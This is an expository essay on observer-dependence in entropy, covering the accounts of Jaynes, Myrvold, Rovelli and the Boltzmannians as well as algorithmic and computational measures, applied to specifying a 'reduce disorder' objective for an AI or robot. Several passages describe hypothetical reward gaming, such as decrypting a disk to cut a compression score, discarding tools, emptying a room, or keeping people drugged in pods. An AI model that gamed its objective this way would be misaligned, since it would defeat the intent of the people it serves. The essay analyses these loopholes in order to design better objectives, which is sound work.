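A physical difference between particles isn't enough either. Myrvold takes an example from the physicist Robert Swendsen. Paint contains suspended particles, each made of many molecules, and perhaps no two have exactly the same number of atoms. If every such difference counted, sliding a divider into a can of paint would lower the paint's entropy, and removing it would raise the entropy again.

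Somebody has to draw up the list of manipulations, but Myrvold denies that this makes entropy subjective, because "nature chooses the response to those manipulations". The list also doesn't have to describe what people can do at present. Climate modellers, for example, vary volcanic emissions to study the effects, although nobody can control those emissions. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, likewise argue that the case for a human-centred thermodynamics supports the view that the theory depends on resources, but does not make it subjective.

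Myrvold presents his view as an old one and collects statements of it. John von Neumann wrote in 1929 that an observer limited to macroscopic measurements finds higher entropies and may be able to extract less work. James Clerk Maxwell wrote in 1877 that confusion is "not a property of material things in themselves". His example was a neatly written memorandum-book, which looks confused to anyone who can read except its owner, but not to someone who cannot read. He thought that energy likewise seems to go to waste only for beings who can direct some forms of it and not others. Maxwell mentions both the mind that perceives order and the being that directs energy, so each side can cite him as a precursor.

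Myrvold concludes that thermodynamics is not a fundamental theory, because the fundamental laws contain no list of manipulations. *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) replies that he gets this result by narrowing what counts as thermodynamics, and that a theory of resources might be fundamental anyway. Someone specifying an AI objective can use Myrvold's definition whichever view is right.

### Interactions that need no observer

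Rovelli remarks that people's knowledge of the molecules in a cup of tea does not cause it to cool. His account defines a system's macroscopic variables as those through which it acts on something outside it, so the observer need not be a person. In *Relative information at the foundation of physics*, Rovelli (2013) uses a thermometer and a piston on a spring as the observer. Many microstates of a gas affect these devices in the same way, and the entropy of the gas relative to the devices measures the number of such microstates. On this view, the way the Sun affects the Earth is objectively hot, although the Sun's microstate is not hot in itself.

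Observers who interact with something differently can disagree about the direction of change, as the colour-seeing observer and the weigher did over the exchange of two balls. Rovelli gives the example of a cup that falls and breaks, which most people would call an increase in disorder. If each fragment landed on a picture of itself, painted on the floor in a colour that most people can't see, someone who could see the colour would find every piece in its proper place. He calls such facts *perspectival* and compares them with the daily turning of the sky, which depends on standing on a rotating planet but not on anyone's opinion. Corichi and Sudarsky similarly hold in *When is S=A/4?*, a paper on black hole entropy, that entropy belongs to a description of a situation. They do not find this worrying in itself, since energy and length are also relative and remain useful.

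Taken strictly, Rovelli's account differs from Myrvold's when equipment exists but nobody uses it. If the Whifnium pistons are in a cupboard while the argon mixes, Myrvold still counts 11.5 J/K, provided the pistons are on the list. For Rovelli, nothing interacting with the argon separates the two kinds, so the entropy that governs its behaviour doesn't change. The gap is narrow, because Rovelli also describes the relevant variables in thermodynamics as those that can be manipulated and measured.

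### Entropy as a property of the individual system

The main opponents of the view that disorder depends on the observer are physicists who follow Boltzmann. In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019), Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues start from the fact that a classical system is always in a definite microstate, whether or not anyone knows which one. That microstate always lies in one macrostate, so the system has a Boltzmann entropy at every moment, just as it has an energy.

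Their target is the view that entropy is Shannon's formula applied to somebody's beliefs about the microstate. They give three arguments against it.

The first concerns an isolated room with a battery-powered heater that may or may not be on. After ten minutes the room has a low entropy S₁ if the heater was off and a high entropy S₃ if it was on. Someone who gives each possibility a probability of one half gets

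$$S_2 = \frac{S_1 + S_3}{2} + k\ln 2,$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant. This is the wrong value in either case. Goldstein and colleagues make a similar complaint about quantum proposals, including one by Šafránek and colleagues, that average the entropy over possible macrostates. The result, they say, is an average entropy and not the entropy.

Goldstein and colleagues' second argument is that beliefs cannot help to explain why heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones, because it does so in distant stars and did so before there were people. They therefore assign the study of belief-based entropy to psychology.

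Finally, belief-based entropy measures how widely someone's probabilities are spread over the microstates and ignores the properties of the microstates themselves, which is why any fully known arrangement of the balls had zero entropy. This is a serious defect for thermodynamics, because those properties determine which way heat flows.

Goldstein and colleagues' own definition groups together microstates that look macroscopically the same, but they admit that different physicists may choose different variables and measure them more or less finely. The philosopher David Wallace has objected that this makes Boltzmann's entropy subjective too. Goldstein and colleagues reply that this entropy gives an objective answer to a question that interests human beings, and that the arbitrariness matters less as the number of particles grows.

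A large number of balls or molecules makes it less important how finely one measures a given variable, but it does not determine which variables to use. For four balls, counting those in the left half lowered the figure from 4 bits to 2.585. For a million balls evenly divided, it lowers the figure only from 1,000,000 bits to about 999,990, so counting hardly matters. But suppose half of the million are red and all the reds are on the left. The colour-blind observer still gets about 999,990 bits, while the colour-seeing observer gets zero. This gap grows in proportion to the number of balls, just as the disagreement over argon grows by one bit per molecule.

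A Boltzmannian could reply that A1 and A2 really are different, so the true entropy rises when they mix, even if nobody ever finds out. Today's value of zero for argon's entropy of mixing would then be wrong, even though no measurement we can now make conflicts with it. By the same reasoning, paint would have an entropy of mixing. A better reply is that each choice of variables defines its own function of the microstate, and that all these functions are objective. This is consistent with the answer to Wallace, but it gives the Boltzmannian no reason, based on the system alone, to prefer one function.

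### The melting ice cube

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore argue against the information view of entropy. If entropy were ignorance, they say, an ice cube would melt when somebody became sufficiently ignorant of it.

Melting a 10-gram ice cube takes about 3,340 J. The ice absorbs this heat at 273 K and gains 12.2 J/K of entropy, while the room supplying it at 293 K loses 11.4 J/K, so the total entropy rises by about 0.8 J/K. Now suppose the cube stays frozen in the freezer, but the person who put it there forgets doing so and thinks it equally likely that the cube is frozen or has melted on the counter. The entropy of that person's beliefs about the water rises by about 6 J/K, half of what the ice would gain by melting.

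Jaynes can reply that forgetting changes the entropy a person assigns to the ice but has no effect on the ice. His 1992 paper also explains melting without mentioning ignorance: as with the shaken box, nearly all possible changes lead to macrostates with more microstates. For the ice cube, an entropy increase of 0.8 J/K means the melted state has roughly e^(6 × 10²²) times as many microstates as the frozen one. Goldstein and colleagues explain the second law in the same way.

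That reply saves Jaynes from absurdity, but he can then no longer claim that information explains the melting. Goldstein and colleagues make this objection to defenders who appeal to what a rational observer *ought* to believe. If a rational observer must spread probability evenly over the macrostate, the formula gives Boltzmann's figure, and referring to belief adds nothing to the physics. Information still affects what a person can plan. Someone who has forgotten where the ice is can't count on using it to run an engine, and a figure that reflects this loss is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for a property of the ice.

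The objection does not apply to the other accounts. On Myrvold's account, losing a tool changes which states count as different but does not turn ice into water. On Rovelli's, the ice melts because of its interactions. On the Boltzmannian account, it melts because its microstate moves into larger macrostates.

Shalizi and Moore also raise a difficulty for the view that nature alone fixes the macrostates. Physicists describe the same fluid by its overall volume and energy, by local densities, or by the number of molecules in each small range of position and velocity, and each description uses a different partition. If nature had fixed a single correct partition, physicists would have to use it, yet both the coarse thermodynamic description and the finer one by local densities are well tested for many systems. Shalizi and Moore's own solution combines the observer's variables with the system's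 dynamics.

### Dependence on variables and arbitrary choice

Three premises are enough to show that entropy depends on a choice of variables:

1. Entropy measures the size of a class of microstates that share the values of certain variables.
2. For some systems, more than one set of variables gives correct predictions about everything that people measure and manipulate within that set.
3. Two such sets can place the same microstate in classes of different sizes.

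A microstate therefore has no entropy until something specifies the variables. None of the premises behind this conclusion mentions minds or beliefs. Jaynes, Rovelli and the Boltzmannians all accept the first premise, and the argon story supports the second and third. Myrvold replaces the first premise with heat flows and a list of manipulations, and reaches a parallel conclusion.

Showing that the choice of variables is arbitrary would require a further premise, that any set of variables serves the purpose at hand as well as any other. None of the four accounts supports this premise. Jaynes requires variables with reproducible connections between them, such as the equation that links a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Someone who has no special pistons but counts A1 and A2 as different will expect 3.5 kJ of work and be unable to extract it. Rovelli's example of coloured balls shows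 that there are very many partitions, but not that all are equally useful. A partition fitted to one shake of the box gives no reason to expect the same result from the next.

To call entropy a matter of opinion, we would also have to assume that two people with the same variables and readings could assign it different values without either being mistaken. This can happen with personal probabilities, but not in the argon story, where the experimenters differ because they use different variables.

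In these examples, a purpose such as extracting work or predicting the next measurement rules out bad choices. A tidy bedroom serves other purposes, such as finding a shirt in the dark, and thermodynamics does not determine which of them the robot should serve.

### Four versions of the instruction

"Reduce disorder" is incomplete on every account, but the missing part differs.

| Account | What the specifier has to name | What "reduce disorder" then means |
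|---|---|---|
| Jaynes | A person, and the variables that person observes or controls | Lower the entropy that this person assigns to the system on the basis of those variables |
| Myrvold | A list of manipulations | Bring the system to a state whose entropy relative to the present one is negative under this list |
| Rovelli | A second system and its interaction with the first | Bring the first system to a state that fewer microstates share in their effect on the second |
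| Goldstein and colleagues | The macroscopic variables and how finely to measure them | Move the system's actual microstate into a smaller macrostate |

Jaynes's version still lets the robot report where the clothes are instead of tidying them. *The thermodynamic meaning of negative entropy* (2010) describes a *standard observer* who knows a fixed set of macroscopic parameters and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. If the instruction refers to that observer, telling the owner where individual socks are no longer counts as progress. This is close to the Boltzmannian version, in which nobody's knowledge affects the score, although the robot still has to estimate which macrostate the room is in.

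To use Rovelli's version, the specifier might name the owner's hand reaching into a drawer. Two arrangements then count as alike if the hand finds the same things in the same drawers, however each shirt is folded.

Under Myrvold's version, two machines can agree on every physical fact about their tanks and still get different goals from the same instruction. Suppose each machine looks after a tank with a mole of A1 on one side of a wall and a mole of A2 on the other, at 300 K, and is told to reduce disorder as measured by its own means. Both can cool the gas to 245 K, but only by first removing the wall. Cooling at constant volume lowers the entropy of the two moles by about 5 J/K. One machine has only ordinary pistons, so by its measure mixing adds no entropy and the whole operation scores −5 J/K. The other also has the two selective pistons, so by its measure mixing adds 11.5 J/K and the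 operation scores +6.5 J/K. The first machine therefore carries out the operation and the second does not.

The specifier can remove the difference by writing a single list of manipulations into the instruction. A reference to "whatever tools you have" would not work, because the better-equipped machine could avoid the penalty for mixing by discarding its selective pistons.

The list also has to name the right party's means. A pharmacy robot that could read a radio tag on every box could fetch any medicine from a random heap as easily as from labelled shelves, so judged by the robot's means, the heap and the shelves may count as equally orderly. A pharmacist who has to find a box by eye would need the shelves, so an instruction meant to help her has to refer to what she can do.

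## Fixing the description by dynamics or by computation

If an instruction refers to what the pharmacist can do, somebody still has to decide which of her abilities count. Some researchers have looked for a description that depends less on such decisions. One approach derives the partition from how the system changes over time, and another measures entropy by the length of a computer program.

### Macrostates that predict their own future

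Shalizi and Moore start from variables that somebody has chosen to observe. They group together records of past observations that give the same probabilities for all later observations. These groups, called *causal states*, form the coarsest partition that keeps all the information the past contains about the future of the chosen variables. They are also *Markovian*, which means that, given the present state, earlier states add nothing to the prediction of later ones.

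Shalizi and Moore look for the coarsest partition that loses no predictive information about the original observations. This requirement rules out lumping every microstate into one macrostate. We could predict with certainty that the system will be in that macrostate tomorrow, but the macrostate carries no information about the observations.

Suppose a bedroom has three states, and an observer looks in once a day and records only "tidy" or "untidy". Consider two possible owners, one who sleeps on top of any clothes on the bed and another who usually puts them away at bedtime.

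| Today | Tidy tomorrow | On the floor tomorrow | On the bed tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Clothes on the floor | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Clothes on the bed, first owner | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Clothes on the bed, second owner | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

With the first owner, an untidy room has a 0.2 chance of being tidy tomorrow wherever the clothes are, so the two untidy states can be merged into one macrostate, giving a two-state Markovian process. With the second owner, the chance is 0.2 or 0.9 depending on where the clothes are, so merging the states loses information. The observer can recover it from her own record, because the clothes are on the floor on the first untidy day and on the bed on any later one. The causal states are "tidy", "untidy since today" and "untidy for longer".

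So once the observer has said what she wants to predict, the behaviour of the room determines whether "untidy" is one macrostate or two. But she still has to choose what to predict because, as Shalizi and Moore put it, "Nature has no preferred questions." She also has to choose how often to look. Their example is an observer who measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year. The molecules mix so thoroughly between measurements that each reading is useless for predicting the next, and the causal partition has only one macrostate.

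A partition that is good for prediction can also be bad for specifying an objective. Suppose the observer of the first owner's room records all three states. Clothes on the floor and clothes on the bed lead to the same future, so the construction merges them, even if the owner would much rather find her bed clear tonight. Shalizi and Moore call such a distinction meaningless, which is reasonable if the aim is to forecast.

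The robot also changes the dynamics. Suppose the tidy state has one arrangement, clothes on the floor have six and clothes on the bed have two. With the first owner, any untidy room scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the robot adopts a policy of clearing the bed in the evening, the room behaves as it does with the second owner, and the untidy macrostate splits. A room with clothes on the floor then scores log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits, although the robot hasn't yet picked anything up. The specifier can prevent this by computing the partition once, for the room as it behaves without the robot.

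Shalizi and Moore suggest comparing sets of variables by the fraction of the information needed to specify the present state that helps to predict the future. For the energy of a cubic centimetre of argon, measured every millisecond, this is 28.9 bits out of 33.3, or 0.87. For the full microstate, predicted a nanosecond ahead, it is about 0.5. This explains why physicists find energy a better variable than the positions of all the molecules. If used to choose objectives, the measure would favour things that seldom change, so it would rank the position of the wardrobe above the position of the socks.

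### Grouping states by how quickly they change into each other

Schulman and Gaveau, in *Coarse grains*, instead put two microstates in the same group if the system passes quickly from one to the other. In one test they simulated a ring of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, and gave a clustering algorithm only distances computed from the transition probabilities. The algorithm grouped states with nearly the same number of magnets pointing up. That number fixes the magnetisation, which a physicist would have chosen to describe the system.

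This has some appeal for a household robot. Different arrangements of a sock drawer that the owner rummages through every morning would count as alike. A whole vase and a broken one would count as different, provided the specifier treats states as alike only when each can quickly turn into the other.

The result depends on what counts as a short time. Schulman and Gaveau also studied a particle that hops at random around a ring of 50 sites. If 10 steps are allowed, sites more than 10 apart can never share a group. With 1,000 steps, the distances between sites range only from 3.87 to 3.96, so all 50 may end up in one group. They accept that entropy is then defined only relative to a time scale. They also offer several definitions of distance without claiming that one is correct, and they usually choose the number of groups themselves.

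They discuss whether carbon-12 and carbon-14 belong in the same group, which is the argon problem with real isotopes. They answer that the dynamics must include the observer, because an instrument that separates the isotopes creates interactions that reach the macroscopic level. The specifier therefore has to name the instruments before the dynamics can determine the groups.

### The shortest program that outputs a state

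The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed general-purpose computer. A million ones have a very short program. A million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of results. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, base a theory of heat and work on this quantity, using a definition by the computer scientist Péter Gács:

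$$S(x) = K(x) + \log_2 \pi(x).$$

Here x is a cell of a coarse-graining, and π(x) is its volume. The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the cell, and the second is the cell's Boltzmann entropy. If the cells are defined by temperature, pressure and similar variables, identifying one takes a few kilobits at most, so the total is almost equal to the Boltzmann entropy. If the cells are tiny and of equal size, the second term is constant and the total varies only with K. Cutting every cell in half lowers the second term by one bit and usually raises the first by one, so the total changes only when the finer detail has a pattern.

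Ebtekar and Hutter mention a bookshelf, whose entropy one can estimate from the set B of arrangements compatible with the way somebody has sorted it. Up to a small constant,

$$K(x) \le K(B) + \log_2 |B| ,$$

because a program can first describe the set and then give the arrangement's number within it. A hundred different books have 100! orders, so a haphazard shelf needs about 525 bits on top of a list of the books. If somebody has sorted them into ten genres of ten, with the genres in a fixed order, the shelf needs about 218 bits plus the length of the sorting rule. An alphabetical shelf needs only the rule.

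Under this definition, a specifier can no longer give any microstate zero entropy by putting it in a group of its own after the fact. The description of the group now counts towards the total, and for a haphazard shelf that description is as long as a description of the shelf. A robot can't lower the entropy by photographing the clothes on the floor either, because Ebtekar and Hutter treat knowledge as something stored in a physical memory, and the room and the photograph together need about as long a program as the room alone. The specifier only has to make sure that the program doesn't get the robot's memory as input.

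The definition doesn't specify which computer to use. The values given by any two computers differ by at most the length of a program that makes one imitate the other. Ebtekar and Hutter assume a pessimistic 12 gibibytes for that program and find a disagreement of less than 10⁻¹² J/K, which is negligible next to the 11.5 J/K for mixing two moles of argon. But this is about 10¹¹ bits, while the bookshelf has 525. Real interpreters are much shorter, but a few hundred bits would be enough to change which of two shelves counts as tidier. With only 16 states, as in the four-ball box, one can always find a computer on which a favoured arrangement has the shortest program. Ebtekar and Hutter would exclude computers with convenient data built in, arguing that a physically small control unit has no room for it. They hope to make that argument rigorous in later work.

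Ebtekar and Hutter also still rely on a partition. They assume a Markovian coarse-graining and a fixed way of writing each cell as a string, and they say it is an open problem under what conditions real systems have such a coarse-graining. They use large cells for heat reservoirs, tiny cells for most other systems, and cells defined by memory contents for computers.

Using the exact microstate does not work either. In his 2011 blog post *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson points out that one can specify the state of a deterministic system by giving its initial state, its rule and the number of steps t. Only t changes, and writing it down takes about log₂ t bits, so a million steps of scrambling raise the state's Kolmogorov complexity K by at most about 20 bits.

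### Why nobody can compute it

The length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound on K(x), and searching for shorter programs can lower that bound. But no general method can prove that a particular state needs a very long program. If one existed, a short program could use it to find a state proven to need at least a billion bits, and then output that state. This would contradict the proof, because the state would have a short program.

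Ebtekar and Hutter argue that thermodynamics needs this limitation. Suppose a quantity K′ replaced K, and a computer could establish that some states have a high K′. A short program could then find such a state x. The same program could be used to erase an existing copy of x without leaving a record of it elsewhere. K′ would drop from a high value to almost nothing, with no compensating increase elsewhere, so K′ could not obey a second law.

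An AI system has to compute or estimate its score, so it needs a substitute for K, such as the size of a file after compression with the standard program gzip. Gzip can't shrink a terabyte of encrypted zeros, because the encrypted data looks random. If a robot with the key decrypts the disk, the compressed size falls to about a gigabyte. K hardly changes, because a short program containing the key could also have produced the encrypted disk. The robot would get an enormous score without visibly changing the room.

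### A demon's free memory

In a 2025 Alignment Forum post, Daniel C, who works with Ebtekar, argues that entropy should be objective. The argument uses Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a small door between two halves of a gas and lets molecules through in only one direction until they are all on one side. Because the laws of physics are reversible, the past must remain recoverable from the present, so the demon's memory must record where the molecules came from.

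Suppose the memory has 1,000 bits and 600 are in use. The demon can absorb another 400 bits from the gas. Daniel C argues that this capacity can't depend on what a bystander believes about the memory, but it can depend on the contents. If the 600 bits are "01" repeated 300 times, the demon can replace them with a short program and free most of the space. If they have no pattern, it can absorb only the 400.

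This is a good argument against putting a bystander's beliefs into the definition, but it applies to an ideal demon with unlimited computing time. A real demon that fails to find the pattern has room for 400 more bits, whatever K is. Two demons with identical memories but different software can therefore do different amounts of work, like the two machines with different pistons. Daniel C's definition, like Ebtekar and Hutter's, relies on a Markovian coarse-graining, a binary encoding and a universal computer.

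### Limiting the length of the measure

Rovelli suggested that the universe's past may have low entropy only relative to the variables we interact with. Matusch (2024) tests this in *Anthropic Selection for a Low-Entropy Past* by asking how much information it would take to write such variables down.

Matusch imagines a world whose state is an N-bit number that increases by one at every step. A measure of entropy should be lowest at the starting state X₀ and rise from there, as |X − X₀| does. Writing this measure down requires specifying X₀, which takes N bits if X₀ is a typical state with no pattern. A computer that stored the measure would then be larger than the universe it was measuring. Yet people calculate entropies with short formulas whose length doesn't grow with the system. Matusch concludes that the universe must have started in a state with a short description, whichever observer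 measures it.

A specifier can borrow the idea by limiting the length of the description of a partition. Rearranging the bookshelf inequality gives

$$\log_2 |B| \ge K(x) - K(B) .$$

A patternless arrangement x of a hundred balls between the two halves of a box has a K(x) of about 100 bits. If the description of a macrostate can be at most 30 bits long, any macrostate containing this arrangement has an entropy of at least about 70 bits. This limit holds even if the specifier has already seen the arrangement, whereas fixing the number of groups helped only if the specifier chose the groups before seeing it.

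Matusch's claim is only about how the length grows with N, because the length in any particular case depends on the programming language. The choice of language makes no difference for a gas with 10²³ molecules, but for a hundred balls it could easily use up the 30 bits. A limit on length also cannot decide between short descriptions. "Group by colour" and "group by weight" are both short, and those partitions led to conflicting conclusions about the box.

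### Low entropy is not structure

In Ebtekar and Hutter's example of a state with low algorithmic entropy, every particle is in one place, so a short program can print the same coordinates repeatedly. A perfect crystal also has low algorithmic entropy. The bookshelf would have less if it held a hundred copies of the same book, and less still if their pages were blank. If a robot could minimise algorithmic entropy, it could lower the bedroom's by emptying it. The specifier can rule this out by requiring the contents to stay the same, but then has to say which changes to a book or a shirt count as leaving it the same.

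Even with the contents fixed, people would not necessarily call a low-scoring arrangement tidy. For example, a shelf sorted by the fifth letter of each title has about as short a description as one sorted alphabetically.

Maximising entropy would be no better, since random noise has the highest entropy. People find things with intermediate entropy interesting. The physicist Sean Carroll illustrated this with milk poured into coffee. The entropy rises throughout, but the cup looks simple at the start, intricate while tendrils of milk are spreading, and simple again once everything has mixed. He asked whether some law explains why the intricacy rises and then falls.

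Aaronson proposed an answer based on *sophistication*, an idea that goes back to Andrei Kolmogorov. The sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest program that lists a set of strings in which x is a typical member. A string of ones has low sophistication because a short program can list the set containing only that string. A random string also has low sophistication, because it is typical of the set of all strings of its length, which a short program can list too. Strings with high sophistication exist, but the known proof constructs them in a contrived way.

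Plain sophistication doesn't work for coffee. After t steps of random mixing, the cup is a typical member of the set of states it could have reached by then. A program can list that set from the initial state, the mixing rule and t, so the sophistication never gets much above log t. Aaronson therefore required the programs to be fast, for example to run in about n log n steps for a string x of n bits. He needed this limit on both the program that produces typical members of the set and the program that reconstructs x with their help. He conjectured that the resulting quantity would rise and fall as the coffee mixes, but had no proof.

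In the comments on the post, Carroll said he preferred to fix a coarse-graining in advance, because human eyes can see only certain features of the cup. Aaronson replied that he had found no satisfactory way to formalise a macrostate, and that the speed limit served the same purpose by excluding regularities nobody could notice in practice. Somebody then has to choose a speed limit instead of a coarse-graining, and Aaronson offered n log n only as an example.

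### The coffee automaton

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, tested the idea on a simulated cup, a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting model, each step swaps one neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles. In the non-interacting model, every cream particle takes a random step, and any number can occupy the same cell.

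They could not compute sophistication, so they measured what they call *apparent complexity*. They replaced each cell with the average over a small square around it, sorted the averages into "mostly coffee", "mixed" and "mostly cream", and compressed the result with gzip. They used the size of the compressed file as the complexity, and the compressed size of the original grid as the entropy.

In both models the entropy rose, while the complexity rose and then fell. The maximum entropy grew with the area of the grid, but the maximum complexity grew only with its width.

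The three categories could create complexity that wasn't in the cup. If the cream thins out smoothly from top to bottom, some row of cells lies at the boundary between two categories. Tiny random differences put some of its cells in one category and some in the other, and gzip needs extra bits to record this speckled line. Aaronson and colleagues therefore switched to seven categories and allowed each cell's category to shift up or down by one, in whatever way made the file smallest. They also proved that apparent complexity never becomes large in the non-interacting model, so the rise they first measured there was probably due largely to the categories. For the interacting model, they have numerical evidence of a real maximum but no proof.

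They defend averaging over nearby cells on the grounds that particles affect their neighbours and people see large features more easily than small ones. They worry, however, that such a measure might reflect the human visual system more than the cup. That would be a defect in a law of physics, but someone specifying that a room should look right to people might welcome it.

Apparent complexity would still be a poor objective. Averaging removes fine noise but not coarse noise, so a machine could get a high score by covering the grid with random blotches slightly larger than the averaging square. The information in the blotches would grow with the area of the grid, so on a large enough grid they would score higher than any pattern of tendrils.

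Measuring complexity by prediction has a similar weakness. Aaronson and colleagues discuss *light-cone complexity*, which is the amount of information that the past of a point in the grid gives about its future. This measure stays high even when the coffee has mixed completely if only one particle moves at each step, because the future repeats nearly the same random pattern as the past. A machine that maximised it could mix the coffee and then keep the particles still.

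### Rewarding computation that starts from humanity

One proposed AI objective is meant to reward the history behind a structure. It uses the physicist Charles Bennett's *logical depth*, which is roughly the running time of the shortest program that outputs a string. Uniform and random strings are both shallow, since a program can print either quickly. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to run.

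Benthall, in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, suggests that a very powerful AI system should maximise

$$g(u) = D(u) - D(u/h) .$$

Here u is a description of the universe, and h is a description of humanity when the objective is set, including DNA, brains, culture and perhaps all of recorded history. D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u/h) is its depth when the program gets h as input. The difference is the computing time saved by starting from h.

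Benthall compares two futures of equal depth, say 1,000 steps. In one, human life has continued. If h takes 800 steps to compute, the program given h needs only the remaining 200, so g is 800. In the other, machines have taken people apart and covered the Earth with crystals that produce grey goo. Knowing h does not help compute this future, so g is zero. Benthall claims only that the objective would keep humanity in existence, and accepts that the result might be far from ideal.

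Commenters on the forum where the proposal appeared raised several objections:

- Physical entropy depends far more on temperature and mixing than on people and objects, and depth might likewise depend mostly on microscopic detail. Benthall replied that h contains the larger features, so the second term picks them out.
- The universe's physics and human brains are both inefficient ways to compute, so the fastest computation from h to u would probably bypass them. For physics, Benthall's answer was to measure depth on a universal machine that simulates physics, since nothing built within physics could outrun it. This makes the choice of computer part of the objective. For brains, his answer was to put whatever matters about them into h, and he accepted that the system might move them onto more efficient hardware.
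- The system could put h through a scrambling function over and over and fill the universe with the output. That output is much easier to compute with h than without it, but contains nothing of value. Benthall doubted that this would maximise g, because scrambling once and copying the result everywhere gives only a limited depth. A commenter answered that the system would just keep scrambling.
- People might survive in pods, drugged and fed selected information, because human freedom would make the universe harder to compute from h. Benthall disagreed, on the view that human choices are among the deepest computations there are.

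The formula supports the objection about scrambling. One way to compute u is to compute h first and then compute u from h, which takes about D(h) + D(u/h) steps. As long as the program that does this is close in length to the shortest program for u, D(u) can't be larger than this sum, so g can't be much larger than D(h). In the example this limit is 800, and the future with people in it reaches it. A universe that is blank apart from an archive containing h also reaches it, because computing that universe takes 800 steps without h and almost none with it. Scrambling h for a million steps adds a million to both D(u) and D(u/h), so g is again 800.

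Benthall also offers a variant that averages running time over many programs, giving more weight to shorter ones, so that every process leading from h contributes to the average. The archive and the scrambled output are still easier to produce with h than without it.

The commenter who raised the possibility of pods also asked why anyone who had written down h would need depth, when they could tell the system not to let h cease to exist. Benthall answered that it is easier to describe everything that might matter about humanity than to say what is essential to it. The commenter pointed out that a direct instruction could use the same broad description. Depth would then help only with defining "cease to exist", and the archive shows that a definition based on depth doesn't require keeping people alive.

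## Drawing the boundary and limiting effects outside it

Benthall's objective takes a description of the whole universe as its input. An instruction to reduce disorder can't apply to the whole universe, because the second law of thermodynamics allows a machine to reduce disorder in one part only by increasing it at least as much elsewhere. Whoever writes the instruction therefore has to specify which part to put in order.

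### Why the total does not fall

The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different microstates of an isolated system never develop into the same microstate. Suppose all 16 arrangements of the four balls are equally likely, and a machine gathers the balls on the left wherever they started. The box now has one possible arrangement instead of 16. Because the box and everything around it form an isolated system, the surroundings must end up in a different microstate for each of the 16 starting arrangements.

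Reversibility also explains Barkan's point that the full-detail entropy of an isolated system stays constant. Each microstate passes its probability to exactly one successor, and Shannon's formula depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which microstates they belong to. If only the arrangement of the balls is uncertain, the list has 16 entries of 1/16 both before the machine starts and after it finishes, so the entropy stays at 4 bits whatever action the machine takes.

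Total coarse-grained entropy can rise, but it can't fall below its starting value. Suppose an observer initially knows only the macrostate and assigns equal probability to each microstate in it. Her coarse-grained entropy then equals the fine-grained entropy, which stays constant from then on. Coarse-grained entropy is never lower than fine-grained entropy, so her later value must be at least as high as her first. Daniel C assumes that the macrostates are Markovian and derives a version of this result for each step, in which the expected change in entropy is never negative.

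An objective of lowering total coarse entropy would therefore give its best score to a future in which as little as possible happens. That future would not be safe, because minimizing the total would give a machine a reason to stop people's metabolism, along with fires and engines. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, which raises the entropy of a room at 293 K by about 29,000 J/K a day, some 2,500 times the increase from mixing two moles of argon.

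### Three ways to pay for order

Daniel C divides the world into an agent, the subsystem it is ordering, and the environment, and finds three ways for the subsystem's entropy to fall.

The agent can release heat into the environment. If someone tilts the box, the balls roll to the left wherever they started, and friction turns their motion into heat. The information about their starting positions is then in the movements of molecules in the box, the floor and the air.

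A machine can also keep the information in its own memory, as Maxwell's demon does. Starting with a blank memory, it records where each ball is and moves the ball if necessary. The box's entropy falls from 4 bits to zero, and the memory's rises from zero to 4 bits.

Finally, it can use information that it already shares with the subsystem. Suppose the machine starts with an accurate record of the balls' positions. The box and the memory each have 4 bits of entropy, but these are the same 4 bits, so the joint entropy is

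$$H(\text{box},\text{memory}) = H(\text{box}) + H(\text{memory}) - I = 4 + 4 - 4 = 4,$$

where I is the information they share. When the machine uses the record to gather the balls on the left, the sum becomes 0 + 4 − 0 = 4. The box is in order, and neither the memory nor the environment has taken on any entropy. Daniel C points out that one can split the demon's work in this way, into copying the positions and then acting on the copy. The copying fills the memory, and the sorting adds nothing further.

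| Stage | Box | Memory | Shared | Passed to surroundings | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with a blank memory | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After tilting the box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| After recording the positions instead | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| After sorting by the record | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A finite memory eventually fills up. Resetting one bit to 0, whatever its value was, merges two possibilities into one, so a bit of entropy has to go elsewhere. In physical units one bit is k ln 2, and heat Q released at temperature T raises the entropy of the surroundings by Q/T. The machine must therefore release at least

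$$Q = kT\ln 2 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{J at 300 K}$$

for each bit it erases. The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed this limit in 1961.

The limit has no practical effect in a bedroom. Erasing a terabyte at the limit would release about 2 × 10⁻⁸ J, while a ten-gram ball that rolls down one centimetre releases about 10⁻³ J. The limit matters to whoever writes the objective because it means a system can't become more ordered unless disorder increases outside it. That person decides whether the robot's memory, the warm air and the corridor count as part of the system.

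### Goals that depend on a boundary

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, uses this bookkeeping to argue that goals depend on how an observer describes a system. A goal-directed system reaches the same end from many starting points. A football may begin anywhere in the stadium and end up in the net, so the entropy of its position falls. Samengo also holds the converse, that if a system's entropy falls, an observer can describe the states it ends in as its goal. But under a complete description of the world, different starting states never lead to the same end state. Goal-directed behaviour therefore appears only under a description that leaves out where the information about the starting point went.

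In the Maxwell's demon example, someone who describes only the gas sees it shrink into the left chamber from any starting arrangement, as if that were its goal. If the description also includes the demon's memory, the entropy stays constant and the apparent goal disappears. Samengo applies the same reasoning to living things. Plants seem to create order because people count what grows every spring as part of the plant, but not the dirt it leaves on the ground every autumn.

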